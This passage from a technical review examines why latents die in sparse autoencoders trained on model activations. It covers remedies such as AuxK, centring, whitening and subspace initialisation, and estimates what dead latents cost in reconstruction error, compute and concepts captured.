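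L1 warm-up, which Gao and colleagues credit to Conerly and colleagues (2024), is meant to prevent dead latents by letting latents learn useful directions before the full penalty pushes their activations down.

### How AuxK trains dead latents

Gao and colleagues designed AuxK along the lines of ghost gradients. They flag a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing, or about 76 steps at their usual batch size. For each token, they compute the error of the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations and decode these alone to get $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the error. The full loss is

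$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

A dead latent therefore competes only with other dead latents, and for more places. Gao and colleagues typically set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512, while $k$ might be 32. If latent $j$ is among those selected and has a positive pre-activation, the extra term gives its encoder row the gradient

$$-2\alpha\,\big(v_j\cdot(e-\hat{e})\big)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}).$$

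The latent's activation rises on inputs where the remaining error points along its decoder column $v_j$, and the column turns towards that error. Once the latent has learned a direction that the live latents miss, it can enter the ordinary top $k$.

AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated every pre-activation for the main loss. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or $k_{\text{aux}}$. In rare cases at large scale, the auxiliary loss became undefined, and they set it to zero on those steps to keep the run from collapsing.

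### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that the latent adds the same direction it detects. The row and column can stop being parallel during training.

A single latent shows why this helps. Let $x' = x - b_{\text{pre}}$, and suppose that only this latent fires, with activation $z = w\cdot x'$ and a decoder column $v$ of length one. The squared error is

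$$\|x' - zv\|^2 = \|x'\|^2 - 2z\,(v\cdot x') + z^2.$$

If $v = w$ at the start, then $v\cdot x' = z$ and the latent reduces the error by $z^2$ as soon as it fires. If $v$ is an unrelated random direction, $v\cdot x'$ averages zero and the error rises by $z^2$ on average. Training then pushes the activation down, and the latent may stop firing before its decoder column has learned a useful direction.

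### From 90 per cent dead to 7 per cent

To test these remedies, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small with $k = 32$. Without either remedy, up to 90 per cent of the latents died. With AuxK, the transposed encoder or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early on and then generally fell for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to using both. They also used both in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, where 7 per cent of the latents were dead.

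These two figures come from different models and widths, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The 7 per cent might also have fallen further with longer training, since Gao and colleagues report that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training.

Other teams have since found large effects at smaller widths. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings for medical search. AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$. These averages come from only three runs per setting, so the remaining counts are uncertain, but the reductions are far larger than the variation between runs.

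A transposed encoder does not always keep latents alive by itself. Wang and colleagues used one in all their dictionaries, yet up to 94 per cent of latents died in their plain TopK runs on attention outputs. Adding AuxK to dictionaries of 32,768 latents left at most about 1 per cent dead on each of the five attention outputs they tested.

### Where AuxK falls short

In Simon and colleagues' version of AuxK, a ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero before decoding, so AuxK does not train latents whose pre-activations are always negative. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also decodes only the positive parts of the pre-activations.

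*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts AuxK to transcoders, which predict the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing one activation vector. Its version of the AuxK formula has no ReLU, so latents with negative pre-activations could in principle receive a gradient. But the method selects the dead latents with the highest scores, so those with very negative pre-activations would probably be the last to benefit.

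The protein model ESM3 shows how much this limitation can matter. In layer 24, where the outlier severity $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75 per cent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. With AuxK, the share fell to about 25 per cent and then stopped falling. That is close to the 30 per cent of latents that the formula $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$ predicts will start out always negative at this $\gamma$, and the formula tends to overestimate for ESM3's middle layers. AuxK therefore seems to have revived most of the latents it could. The match could be partly luck, because training also turns some live latents always negative.

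AuxK can prevent many of those new deaths when the offset is moderate. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, new deaths cancelled about half of the recovery of outranked latents without AuxK, but almost none of it with AuxK. At $\gamma = 30$, they cancelled nearly all of the recovery with or without AuxK. In Simon and colleagues' worst models, at least 75 per cent of latents were dead even with AuxK.

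One of their results does not fit this explanation well. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the share of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps. Nearly half the latents should start always negative at this $\gamma$, and the bias moves too slowly to revive them in that time. In a separate test at the same $\gamma$ with 8,192 latents, more than 84 per cent stayed dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest. The difference suggests that recovery also depends on the dictionary's size or other settings.

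A very low L0 can leave latents dead even without a large offset. *SynthSAEBench* found that dead latents persisted at an L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss. The problem was worst in Matryoshka dictionaries, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. The dead latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for counting them as dead. This suggests that training had settled on a poor solution that made little use of them. An auxiliary loss adapted to the Matryoshka design left fewer latents dead.

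### Removing the offset before training

Mean-centring starts $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the mean activation vector $\mu$ instead of at zero. This removes every latent's constant shift $w_i\cdot\mu$ from the start, so the bias doesn't have to learn the mean during training. Running the SAE takes no extra compute.

Centring alone kept the dead share on ESM3 layer 24 near zero throughout training, whereas AuxK left 25 per cent dead. The dictionary trained with centring also captured more known biological concepts. On AlphaFold3, centring cut the share of latents that start out dead from 98 per cent to below 5 per cent. Simon and colleagues also tried another common preprocessing step, rescaling each activation vector to the same length, but this left about 20 per cent dead on ESM3 because it does not remove the offset.

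Subtracting the arithmetic mean can make matters worse if a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Those tokens pull the mean away from the typical activation, so subtracting it gives ordinary tokens a new offset. Simon and colleagues instead subtract the geometric median, a more robust centre defined as the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. They estimate it from 500 tokens, and it was close to the mean in 15 of their 19 models. For each of the other four, the table shows the share of latents that start out dead in the layer where the choice of centre matters most.

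| Model and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

ModernBERT is a language model, so this problem isn't confined to vision and biology.

If Gao and colleagues kept their usual geometric-median bias in the runs without remedies, an offset can't be the main reason up to 90 per cent of those latents died. Centring and AuxK therefore address different problems, and a wide dictionary may need both.

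The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ can also cancel the offset. Conerly and colleagues (2025), in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, choose each latent's starting bias so that it fires at a target rate. If the signal is normally distributed with standard deviation $s_i$ and the target rate is $p$, the required bias is

$$b_i = -\,w_i\cdot\mu - s_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

The first term removes the latent's shift, and the second sets how often the signal raises its pre-activation above zero. This method suits L1 and JumpReLU training, where a latent fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds a threshold. Under TopK, a latent with a weak signal could have a positive pre-activation at the target rate and still never reach the top $k$. Simon and colleagues mention this method but do not test it, so its effect can't be compared with that of centring.

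### When the activations vary in few directions

After centring, a latent can still be dead because its encoder row has little overlap with the few directions in which the activations vary most. PCA whitening removes this cause by rotating the centred activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Every encoder row of length one then produces pre-activations with the same variance.

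Whitening left no latents dead at initialisation in any of Simon and colleagues' 19 models, including the genome model Evo1. But it also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, whitening makes an error of a given size count 1,000 times more in the lower-variance direction than in the other. The SAE could therefore use latents to reconstruct noise, although Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved the quality of SAE latents.

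Wang and colleagues leave the data unchanged and instead change where the latents start. Their method, Active Subspace Initialisation (ASI), finds the $d_{\text{init}}$ strongest principal directions of the activations. If these directions form the columns of a matrix $V$, ASI replaces each random decoder column $v_i$ with its projection and copies the result into the encoder:

$$v_i \leftarrow VV^{\top}v_i, \qquad w_i = v_i.$$

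Every latent then starts in directions where the activations vary strongly. On activations with 4,096 coordinates, any $d_{\text{init}}$ from 256 to 2,048 worked well, and Wang and colleagues used 768 by default. The table compares ASI with plain TopK and AuxK on attention outputs, with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$.

| Attention output | Dead, plain TopK | Dead, AuxK | Dead, ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
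| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 (79%) | 98 (0.3%) | 5,308 (16%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 (49%) | 55 (0.2%) | 4 (0.01%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 (47%) | 332 (1.0%) | 27 (0.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 (58%) | 4 (0.01%) | 7 (0.02%) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 (50%) | 66 (0.2%) | 566 (1.7%) |

AuxK left fewer latents dead on three of the five layers, but ASI gave a slightly lower reconstruction error on all five. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 directions were too many for layer 7, which has the lowest effective rank of the three Llama layers.

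Wang and colleagues started both biases at zero, so the activations' nonzero mean may have caused some of the deaths under plain TopK. ASI could also reduce those deaths, because any part of the mean outside the chosen directions no longer affects the pre-activations. Centring the activations without ASI would show how much of the improvement comes from reducing the mean's effect.

ASI did little for the residual stream of layer 15, whose activations vary in many directions. Plain TopK training still left 46 per cent of 32,768 latents dead there at $k = 32$ and 8 per cent at $k = 64$, so ASI does not solve every case of widespread latent death in a language model. It also failed when training began with many active latents per input and gradually reduced the number. The latents drifted from their starting directions during that early phase. Wang and colleagues suggest training on only the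 strongest components until L0 reaches its target, then on the full activations.

In the most extreme cases, ASI has too few useful directions in which to initialize latents. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found a low share of dead latents only when $d_{\text{init}}$ was 1 or 2, which means that all latents start on the same line or plane.

### Dictionaries of up to a million latents

ASI alone left more dead latents than AuxK at the largest width that Wang and colleagues tested, about 1 million latents on the layer 15 attention output, though its reconstruction error was lower. The dead share fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent only when they also replaced the Adam optimiser with SparseAdam.

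SparseAdam prevents the oversized updates that Adam can make when a latent fires after a long inactive period. It changes the latent's weights and running averages only when the gradient isn't zero, so the averages don't shrink and the weights don't move while the latent is inactive. Oversized updates should become more common as dictionaries widen, because the average latent fires less often.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scores latents with a measure based on cosine similarity instead of the usual dot product between the encoder row and the input. Without an auxiliary loss, a version with a separate setting for each latent lowered the share of dead latents on all three Qwen3-8B layers tested, from 61 to 41 per cent on layer 9, from 83 to 72 per cent on layer 18 and from 78 to 28 per cent on layer 27. A version with one shared setting left 85 per cent dead on layer 18, slightly more than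 the dot product did. With an auxiliary loss and 65,536 latents, almost none were dead under either score, so the new score adds little for keeping latents alive when the recipe already includes AuxK.

### Choosing a remedy

Simon and colleagues recommend two measurements before training, both of which need only one batch of activations. The first is $\gamma$, calculated after rescaling the activation vectors to a common length. Centring is essential if $\gamma$ is high, but they recommend it for most models because it adds almost no overhead.

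The second measurement is the effective rank of the centred activations, calculated from their variances. If it is below about 2 per cent of the number of coordinates, the recommended fix is PCA whitening, or ASI with a small $d_{\text{init}}$ for those who would rather not change the loss.

The 2 per cent threshold is conservative. For each of their 19 models, Simon and colleagues list the layer with the most dead latents after centring. In the 11 layers above the threshold, centring left at most 1 per cent of latents dead. In the eight below it, centring left 21 to 73 per cent dead in five layers but no more than 2.3 per cent in the other three.

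A model can pass these tests at 8,192 latents and still have many latents die in a much wider dictionary. GPT-2 passes easily, with no dead latents after centring even in its worst layer, yet up to 90 per cent of latents died in Gao and colleagues' dictionaries of 2 million latents on the same model. At that width, AuxK and a transposed encoder are worth using regardless of the two measurements.

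A more direct check is to initialise the dictionary at its planned width and $k$ and count the latents that never fire on a sample large enough for that width. This needs no training and would reveal most deaths caused by an offset or by low-rank activations. Deaths caused by sparsity pressure or the optimiser appear only during training, so the count needs repeating then.

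## How much capacity do dead latents cost?

If half the latents in a wide dictionary are dead, its reconstruction error rises by only about 5 per cent, according to a scaling law from Gao and colleagues. The dictionary can lose a much larger share of its concepts, perhaps close to half. Latents for rare concepts seldom fire, so losing many of them adds little to the average error.

### Reconstruction error

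Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised MSE of their TopK dictionaries on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the width $n$ grows. The second is the error that remains at a given $k$ no matter how wide the dictionary is, perhaps because part of the activation vector is unstructured noise. The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of coordinates.

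At $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.47 and the formula becomes

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199.$$

For 4,194,304 latents, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.199, for a total of 0.324. Gao and colleagues' training methods left few latents dead, so the width in their fit is close to the live count. We can therefore estimate the effect of dead latents by replacing $n$ with the live count. If half the latents are dead, the first term rises by 12 per cent to 0.140 and the total by about 5 per cent to 0.339.

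| Dead share of 4,194,304 latents | Live latents | Rise in the reducible term | Rise in total normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.90 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| 35% | 2.73 million | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.10 million | 12% | 5% |
| 65% | 1.47 million | 19% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.42 million | 45% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the surviving latents are as good as those of a narrower dictionary with no dead latents. They could be worse, for example if an offset in the activations forces many of them to reproduce the mean. They could also be slightly better, because training selected them from a larger pool of starting directions.

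Gao and colleagues report "substantially worse MSE" in their runs without remedies for dead latents, where up to 90 per cent of latents died. They give no figure with that statement, but a rise in MSE of nearly a fifth would be consistent with it.

A larger $k$ makes the reducible term more sensitive to the live count. At $k = 128$, halving the live count raises that term by 17 per cent, but the term is also a smaller part of the total, so the total still rises by about 5 per cent.

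The lost capacity can also be expressed as a loss of sparsity. With half of the 4 million latents dead, $k$ would have to rise from 32 to about 40 to restore the original error. Each token would then have a quarter more active latents for a researcher to interpret.

Error depends so weakly on width partly because the choice of latents already carries a lot of information. There are about $2^{586}$ ways to choose 32 latents from 4,194,304. Halving the dictionary reduces this to about $2^{554}$, a loss of 32 bits out of 586. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing dictionaries of different widths by error alone, because a wider dictionary has more combinations and can reach a lower error more easily. In the extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without revealing any structure.

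A small rise in reconstruction error can hurt the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. Only 7 per cent of that dictionary's latents were dead, so a dictionary with few dead latents can still lose a good deal of the information the model uses.

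### Half the width with as many live latents

A comparison at two widths supports using the live count in the formula. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Their baseline was a gated SAE, which uses separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly, so that the sparsity penalty does not shrink the activations.

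In a sign-aware SAE, activations can also be negative, so a single latent can represent two opposite directions, while an ordinary SAE needs two latents. If a fraction $p$ of all features came in exactly opposite pairs, the sign-aware dictionary would need only $1 - p/2$ times the width of an ordinary one.

The table compares the sign-aware dictionary of 16,384 latents with gated SAEs of both widths, at an L0 of 64. A positive difference in $R^2$, which is one minus the normalised MSE, means that the sign-aware dictionary reconstructed the activations better. Differences in the dead share are in percentage points.

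| Activations | $R^2$ against 32,768 gated latents | Dead share | $R^2$ against 16,384 gated latents | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −73.5 | +0.017 | −47.6 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 |
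| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 |

The sign-aware dictionary was half as wide as the gated SAE but roughly matched or exceeded it in all six cases, and its dead share was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. It did not always have fewer live latents, however. On Pythia's MLP output, 73.7 per cent of the gated SAE's latents were dead, which left about 8,600 live. Almost none of the sign-aware dictionary's latents were dead, so it had about 16,350 live latents, nearly twice as many.

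The two gated SAEs are easier to compare because they differ mainly in width. On the same activations, about 48 per cent of the narrower SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 8,550 live. Doubling the width therefore added almost no live latents, and $R^2$ rose by only about 0.001. Applied to nominal width, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an error about 8 per cent higher in the narrower SAE, but the measured difference was well under 1 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the formula comes from a different model and training method, but it suggests that the error depends more on the number of live latents than on nominal width.

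The differences in the table imply that the wider gated SAE had fewer live latents than the narrower one in three other cases: SmolLM3's MLP output and the residual streams of both models. The wider SAE's $R^2$ was also slightly lower in all three. Every run used about 58 million activation vectors, so the wider dictionaries had half as many training examples per latent. Longer training might have given the extra latents more use.

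The live count is less useful for comparing different kinds of SAE. On Pythia's MLP output, Wieciech and colleagues also trained AbsTopK, which allows negative activations and keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. None of its 32,768 latents were dead, but its $R^2$ was only 0.666. The gated SAE of the same width reached 0.711 with 73.7 per cent of its latents dead. AbsTopK also used a different encoder design, so the selection rule may not account for the whole gap.

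Some of the sign-aware dictionary's advantage may also come from latents that serve two functions, one for each sign. In the half-width dictionaries for MLP outputs, 28 per cent of latents on Pythia and 77 per cent on SmolLM3 fired often enough with both signs for Wieciech and colleagues to measure each side separately. The second sign therefore seems to add capacity, although a blinded audit rarely found that the two sides had recognisably opposite meanings.

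### Wasted computation and memory

A dead latent still uses computation, because the encoder must calculate its pre-activation on every token to determine that it doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for most of the other large matrix operations in training, mainly by processing only the active latents. In theory, this reduces the computation by up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass still covers the whole dictionary, and in practice it accounts for much of the remaining computation. The pre-activations also take up much of the memory.

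If half the latents are dead, about half of the forward pass produces nothing useful. Templeton and colleagues report that training compute for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries grows with the width multiplied by the number of steps. By the end of training, 65 per cent of the latents in the widest dictionary were dead, so each step used about 2.9 times as much compute per live latent as it would have in a fully live dictionary. The waste over the whole run was smaller if many latents were useful before they died.

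A narrower dictionary trained the same way would also have had many dead latents. The widest dictionary had about 11.7 million live latents, but a dictionary with a nominal width of 11.7 million would probably have had only about 5.6 million, based on the power law that fits the Sonnet series. Keeping all 11.7 million alive would have required changing the training method.

AuxK can add less computation than dead latents waste. If it adds 10 per cent, it reduces the computation per live latent when it keeps more than 10 extra latents alive for every 100 that would have survived without it. If it prevents all deaths, it meets this threshold whenever more than about 9 per cent of the dictionary would otherwise be dead.

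The computation that dead latents waste is easier to avoid when running a finished SAE, because deleting a latent that never fires in a sample leaves the reconstruction unchanged on every input in that sample. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues trained on the layer 7 attention output of Llama-3.1-8B, with 65,536 latents and $k = 32$, has about 537 million encoder and decoder weights. About 505 million of them belong to dead latents, so deleting those latents would leave about 32 million weights. But deletion can't recover the computation already used in training, and it may remove latents for concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

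### Protein concepts

Simon and colleagues measured the cost in concepts more directly, using the protein model ESM3. They tested whether single latents could identify each of 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. A concept counted as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an $F_1$ score above 0.7. This score combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent indicates it) with recall (how many of the concept's instances the latent finds). The test used 10,000 protein sequences, and all the dictionaries had $k = 16$.

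| Width | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centring the narrowest dictionary, which had 2,048 latents, let it capture 39 more concepts, while quadrupling its width without centring added only 12.

The number of live latents may not explain the whole gain from centring. In the earlier comparison with AuxK on the same layer, about 75 per cent of latents were dead without centring. If the share was similar here, the widest uncentred dictionary had about 2,050 live latents, nearly as many as the narrowest centred one, but captured 73 concepts compared with 100. The share at $k = 16$ could well have been higher than 75 per cent, which would explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from the centred dictionary's live latents being better at capturing concepts.

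A dictionary trained on activation vectors rescaled to a common length captured fewer concepts than the uncentred one, even though only about 20 per cent of its latents were dead. This is further evidence that the number of live latents is not enough to measure a dictionary's capacity.

Experiments on artificial data show that the surviving latents can match the true directions poorly. Simon and colleagues generated activations from 100 known directions in 50 dimensions and added a large offset, with an outlier severity of 40. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in a dictionary of 100 latents. The cosine similarity averaged 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it. A dictionary of 100 random directions would score about 0.35. If only 10 latents had survived and each had matched a different true direction exactly, the score would still have been about 0.42, so the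 uncentred dictionary had fewer than 10 accurate directions.

Simon and colleagues also used a separate model to score how similar the inputs that most strongly activate each latent are to one another. On ESM3, centring roughly doubled the number of latents scoring above 0.5. If three-quarters of the uncentred dictionary was dead in this test too, centring quadrupled the number of live latents, so the share of live latents scoring above 0.5 fell. The count therefore supports the claim that centring gives more good latents, but it doesn't show that the typical live latent is better.

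These results probably overstate the capacity lost to dead latents in autoencoders trained on ordinary language models, because ESM3's activations have a large offset that also affects the live latents. Simon and colleagues selected the 187 concepts from a set of 833, keeping those that had reached an $F_1$ above 0.3 in an earlier analysis of another protein model, ESM2, so the table doesn't show how well either kind of dictionary captures harder concepts.

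### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues found that the number of live latents predicts how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that mentioned it and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

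Templeton and colleagues then compared the results with how often each concept's name appears in data similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones often did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped.

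| Width | Live latents | Approximate frequency for an even chance | The same if no latents were dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 4,194,304 | 2.73 million | 1 in 2.73 million | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million | 1 in 33.6 million |

By this rule, dead latents make almost no difference in the narrowest dictionary. In the widest, a concept has to be about 2.9 times as common to have an even chance of getting its own latent as it would if no latents were dead.

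How many concepts this excludes depends on how many rare concepts there are. Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The number of concepts frequent enough to be represented would then be proportional to the number of live latents, so a dictionary with 65 per cent of its latents dead would miss 65 per cent of the concepts it could otherwise represent. If frequency were instead inversely proportional to rank to the power of 1.5, the dictionary would miss about 50 per cent. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the same dead share in a dictionary of 4 million latents raises the total reconstruction error by only 7 per cent.

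These estimates of lost concepts are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a revived latent might duplicate an existing one instead of representing a missing concept. A concept without its own latent can also be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could identify together. A search for a single New York City latent would miss this combination.

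Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs in their widest dictionary, although Sonnet could list them all when asked. They take this as evidence that the model contains many more features than they found. Dead latents could account for some of the missing boroughs, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

Differences in training length could also explain the relation between frequency and live count. The wider Sonnet dictionaries had more live latents, but their training lengths differed too, and a dictionary can only learn a concept that appears often enough in its training data. If each concept needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the data required grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Reviving all the dead latents in the widest dictionary might then bring little benefit without about 2.9 times as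 much data. Training the same dictionary on the same data with a far lower dead share would separate the effect of live count from the effect of training length.

The 10-million-token test can also miss working latents for concepts this rare, so it may undercount live latents in the widest dictionary in the range where new concepts are starting to get their own latents.

The problem grows with width. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A latent that fires only on that concept would have a 99 per cent chance of counting as dead in their test, so measuring such a dictionary's capacity would require a sample of several billion tokens.

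## Is the number of live latents what limits a wide dictionary?

If live latents limit a wide dictionary, raising their number at a fixed width should improve reconstruction or the recovery of concepts, and adding width without raising the number of live latents should improve neither. If either prediction fails, something other than the live count limits the dictionary.

The answer can depend on the choice of $Q$. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and point out that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

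The test is also hard to run because researchers don't set the live count directly. They choose the width, $k$, the data and a remedy for dead latents, and training determines the live count. Anything that raises the count also changes something else. Mean-centring, for example, revives dead latents, but it also means the live ones no longer need to reproduce the mean. An improvement that accompanies a higher live count may therefore have another cause.

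### Where the live count does bind

Earlier results fit the claim that the number of live latents limits a wide dictionary. Doubling the width of a gated SAE on Pythia-1B added almost no live latents and hardly changed the error. In the Sonnet dictionaries, the number of live latents predicted how rare a concept could be and still have its own latent.

Artificial data allow a sharper test because the number of features is known. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used SynthSAEBench to generate activations from 16,384 features and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), roughly the average similarity between the learned directions and the true directions paired with them. They also used the $F_1$ score to measure how well the latents detected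 the rarest quarter of the features.

The table includes the paper's own method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly revises its estimate of which latents are active, lowering the estimate for a latent when an overlapping one already accounts for the input. The mean-field method is also iterative but learns its dictionary with Adam. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the remaining error. The figures for modified recipes come from single runs, and the others are averages over three runs.

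| Training method | Dead of 16,384 | L0 | MCC | $F_1$ on rare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 45 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 5,159 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK, modified | 495 | 35 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 35 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 45 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| L1 | 149 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
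| Mean-field with Adam | 570 | 54 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If every live latent matched its feature perfectly and the dead ones contributed nothing, the MCC would equal the live share. The live share is therefore a ceiling on the MCC, though only an approximate one, because the direction of a dead latent can still resemble a feature. Plain JumpReLU had a ceiling of 0.51 and scored 0.48, so it could hardly have improved without more live latents. Plain BatchTopK had a ceiling of 0.90 but scored only 0.54, so something other than the number of live latents limited its score.

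At a fixed width, the modified recipes give the best evidence that the number of live latents is the limit. Vafaii and colleagues resampled dead latents for JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and for BatchTopK they reserved a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation. On the same random seed, the JumpReLU dictionary gained 7,702 live latents and 0.38 in MCC. If the rest of the dictionary had stayed the same, the additional latents could have added up to 0.47, enough to explain the whole gain.

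The BatchTopK dictionary had only 1,073 more live latents, which could account for at most 0.07 of its 0.28 improvement. Most of the improvement must have come from better directions for latents that would have been live anyway. All the modified recipes also lowered the learning rate late in training and changed the target L0, so even the JumpReLU result does not isolate the effect of revival.

### Data that need few latents

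Dead latents are harmless if the live ones are already sufficient for the data. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that even an optimal dictionary can contain such dead latents. He studies L1 dictionary learning without an encoder, so each input gets the activations that exactly minimise the loss.

With a very weak penalty, the best dictionary reconstructs every input and uses as little total activation as possible. If a latent's direction has length one and points from the bias to an input, the activation it needs equals the distance from the bias to that input. Any combination of latents with other directions needs more in total, because it takes a longer route to the same point. Inputs on the same ray from the bias can share a latent, so the dictionary needs only one latent per ray. The best bias is the geometric median of the inputs.

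Dorrell's example is a cross-shaped set of points in two dimensions. The geometric median lies at the centre, and four rays cover all the points. He trained a dictionary of 30 latents on this data, and only four ever fired. Reviving the 26 dead latents could not have lowered the loss.

With a stronger penalty, we can check whether another latent would help. Suppose a new latent points along the reconstruction error $e_i$ of one input and fires only on that input, with a small activation $\varepsilon$. The squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon\|e_i\|$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon$. The latent is worth adding if $\|e_i\| > \lambda/2$, so no new latent can help if

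$$\max_i \|e_i\| \le \lambda/2.$$

(Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$, which makes his threshold $\lambda$.) A dictionary that is at a local optimum and passes this test is the best possible at any width.

However, the theory doesn't suggest that real SAEs have more latents than they need. Activation vectors with thousands of coordinates are unlikely to lie on a few shared rays. If nearly every token has its own ray, the same argument implies that the best dictionary has one latent for every data point. Dorrell concludes that latents can keep splitting until the dictionary reaches that limit. The L1 loss would then be lower with millions more live latents, but a latent that stands for only one token hardly represents a concept.

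One poorly reconstructed token is enough to fail the test, so most SAEs trained on real text would probably fail it. Failing also doesn't mean that a trained encoder could pick out that token without firing on others. The theory doesn't cover TopK training, where the evidence from language models is against a surplus. Gao and colleagues found substantially worse reconstruction when most latents were dead.

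### Live latents that recover little

A live latent may represent a feature badly. In Vafaii and colleagues' comparison, matching pursuit left about two latents dead and had an MCC of 0.81, while BeFOND left fewer than one dead and had an MCC of 0.90. The modified BatchTopK dictionary had 504 dead latents but matched the MCC of matching pursuit. The L1 dictionary had fewer dead latents than the mean-field one but a much lower MCC.

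The gap was larger in narrower dictionaries, which had 4,096 latents for the same 16,384 features. In 18 runs on activations with 256 to 1,536 coordinates, L1 training left no latents dead and scored between 0.58 and 0.60. BeFOND also left none dead, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on activations with 384 coordinates or more.

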